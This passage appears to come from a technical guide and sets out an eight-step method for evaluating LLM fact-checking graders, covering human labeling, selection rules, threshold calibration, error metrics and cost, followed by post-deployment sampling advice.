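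A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Collect claims from the model whose output needs checking, with the same documents that the checker will see. Invented errors or another model's claims can give misleading results, as the failures of conformal filtering show.
2. Have two people label each claim without seeing any checker's verdict, and have a third settle disagreements. Write down beforehand how to treat claims that are only partly supported. If the labelers often disagree, no checker's score will mean much.
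3. Fix the selection rule before running the models. Hisada and colleagues treated a grader as good enough if its score was reliably no more than three points below the best one. They then preferred a local model, followed by the cheapest closed one. They also planned to exclude any grader that gave unreadable answers more than 1% of the time or whose repeated runs agreed on less than 90% of decisions.
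4. Test at least one small trained classifier, one open model of around 30B, one cheap closed model and one strong closed model. Try each with and without reasoning, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
5. If a checker gives scores, choose its cutoff on one half of the labeled claims and measure its accuracy on the other half. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers recommend trying this, although they found that it helps the strongest language models little.
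6. Calculate recall, false alarms and precision at the real error rate, separately for each subject or document type. If reviewers will rely on the checker's explanation, also count how often it identifies the right error.
7. For a two-stage system or a panel, measure how often the models are wrong on the same claims. In Kohli's data, about 200 labeled items were enough for a stable estimate of the panel's effective size.
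8. Add the cost of reading the alarms to the cost of running the model, and compare the totals.

After deployment, reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the accepted claims. If they read 300 and find no errors, the error rate among accepted claims is probably below 1%. That rate can change with a new version of the model that writes the claims, a new prompt or a new kind of document, even if the checker stays the same, so each of these changes is a reason to repeat the test.
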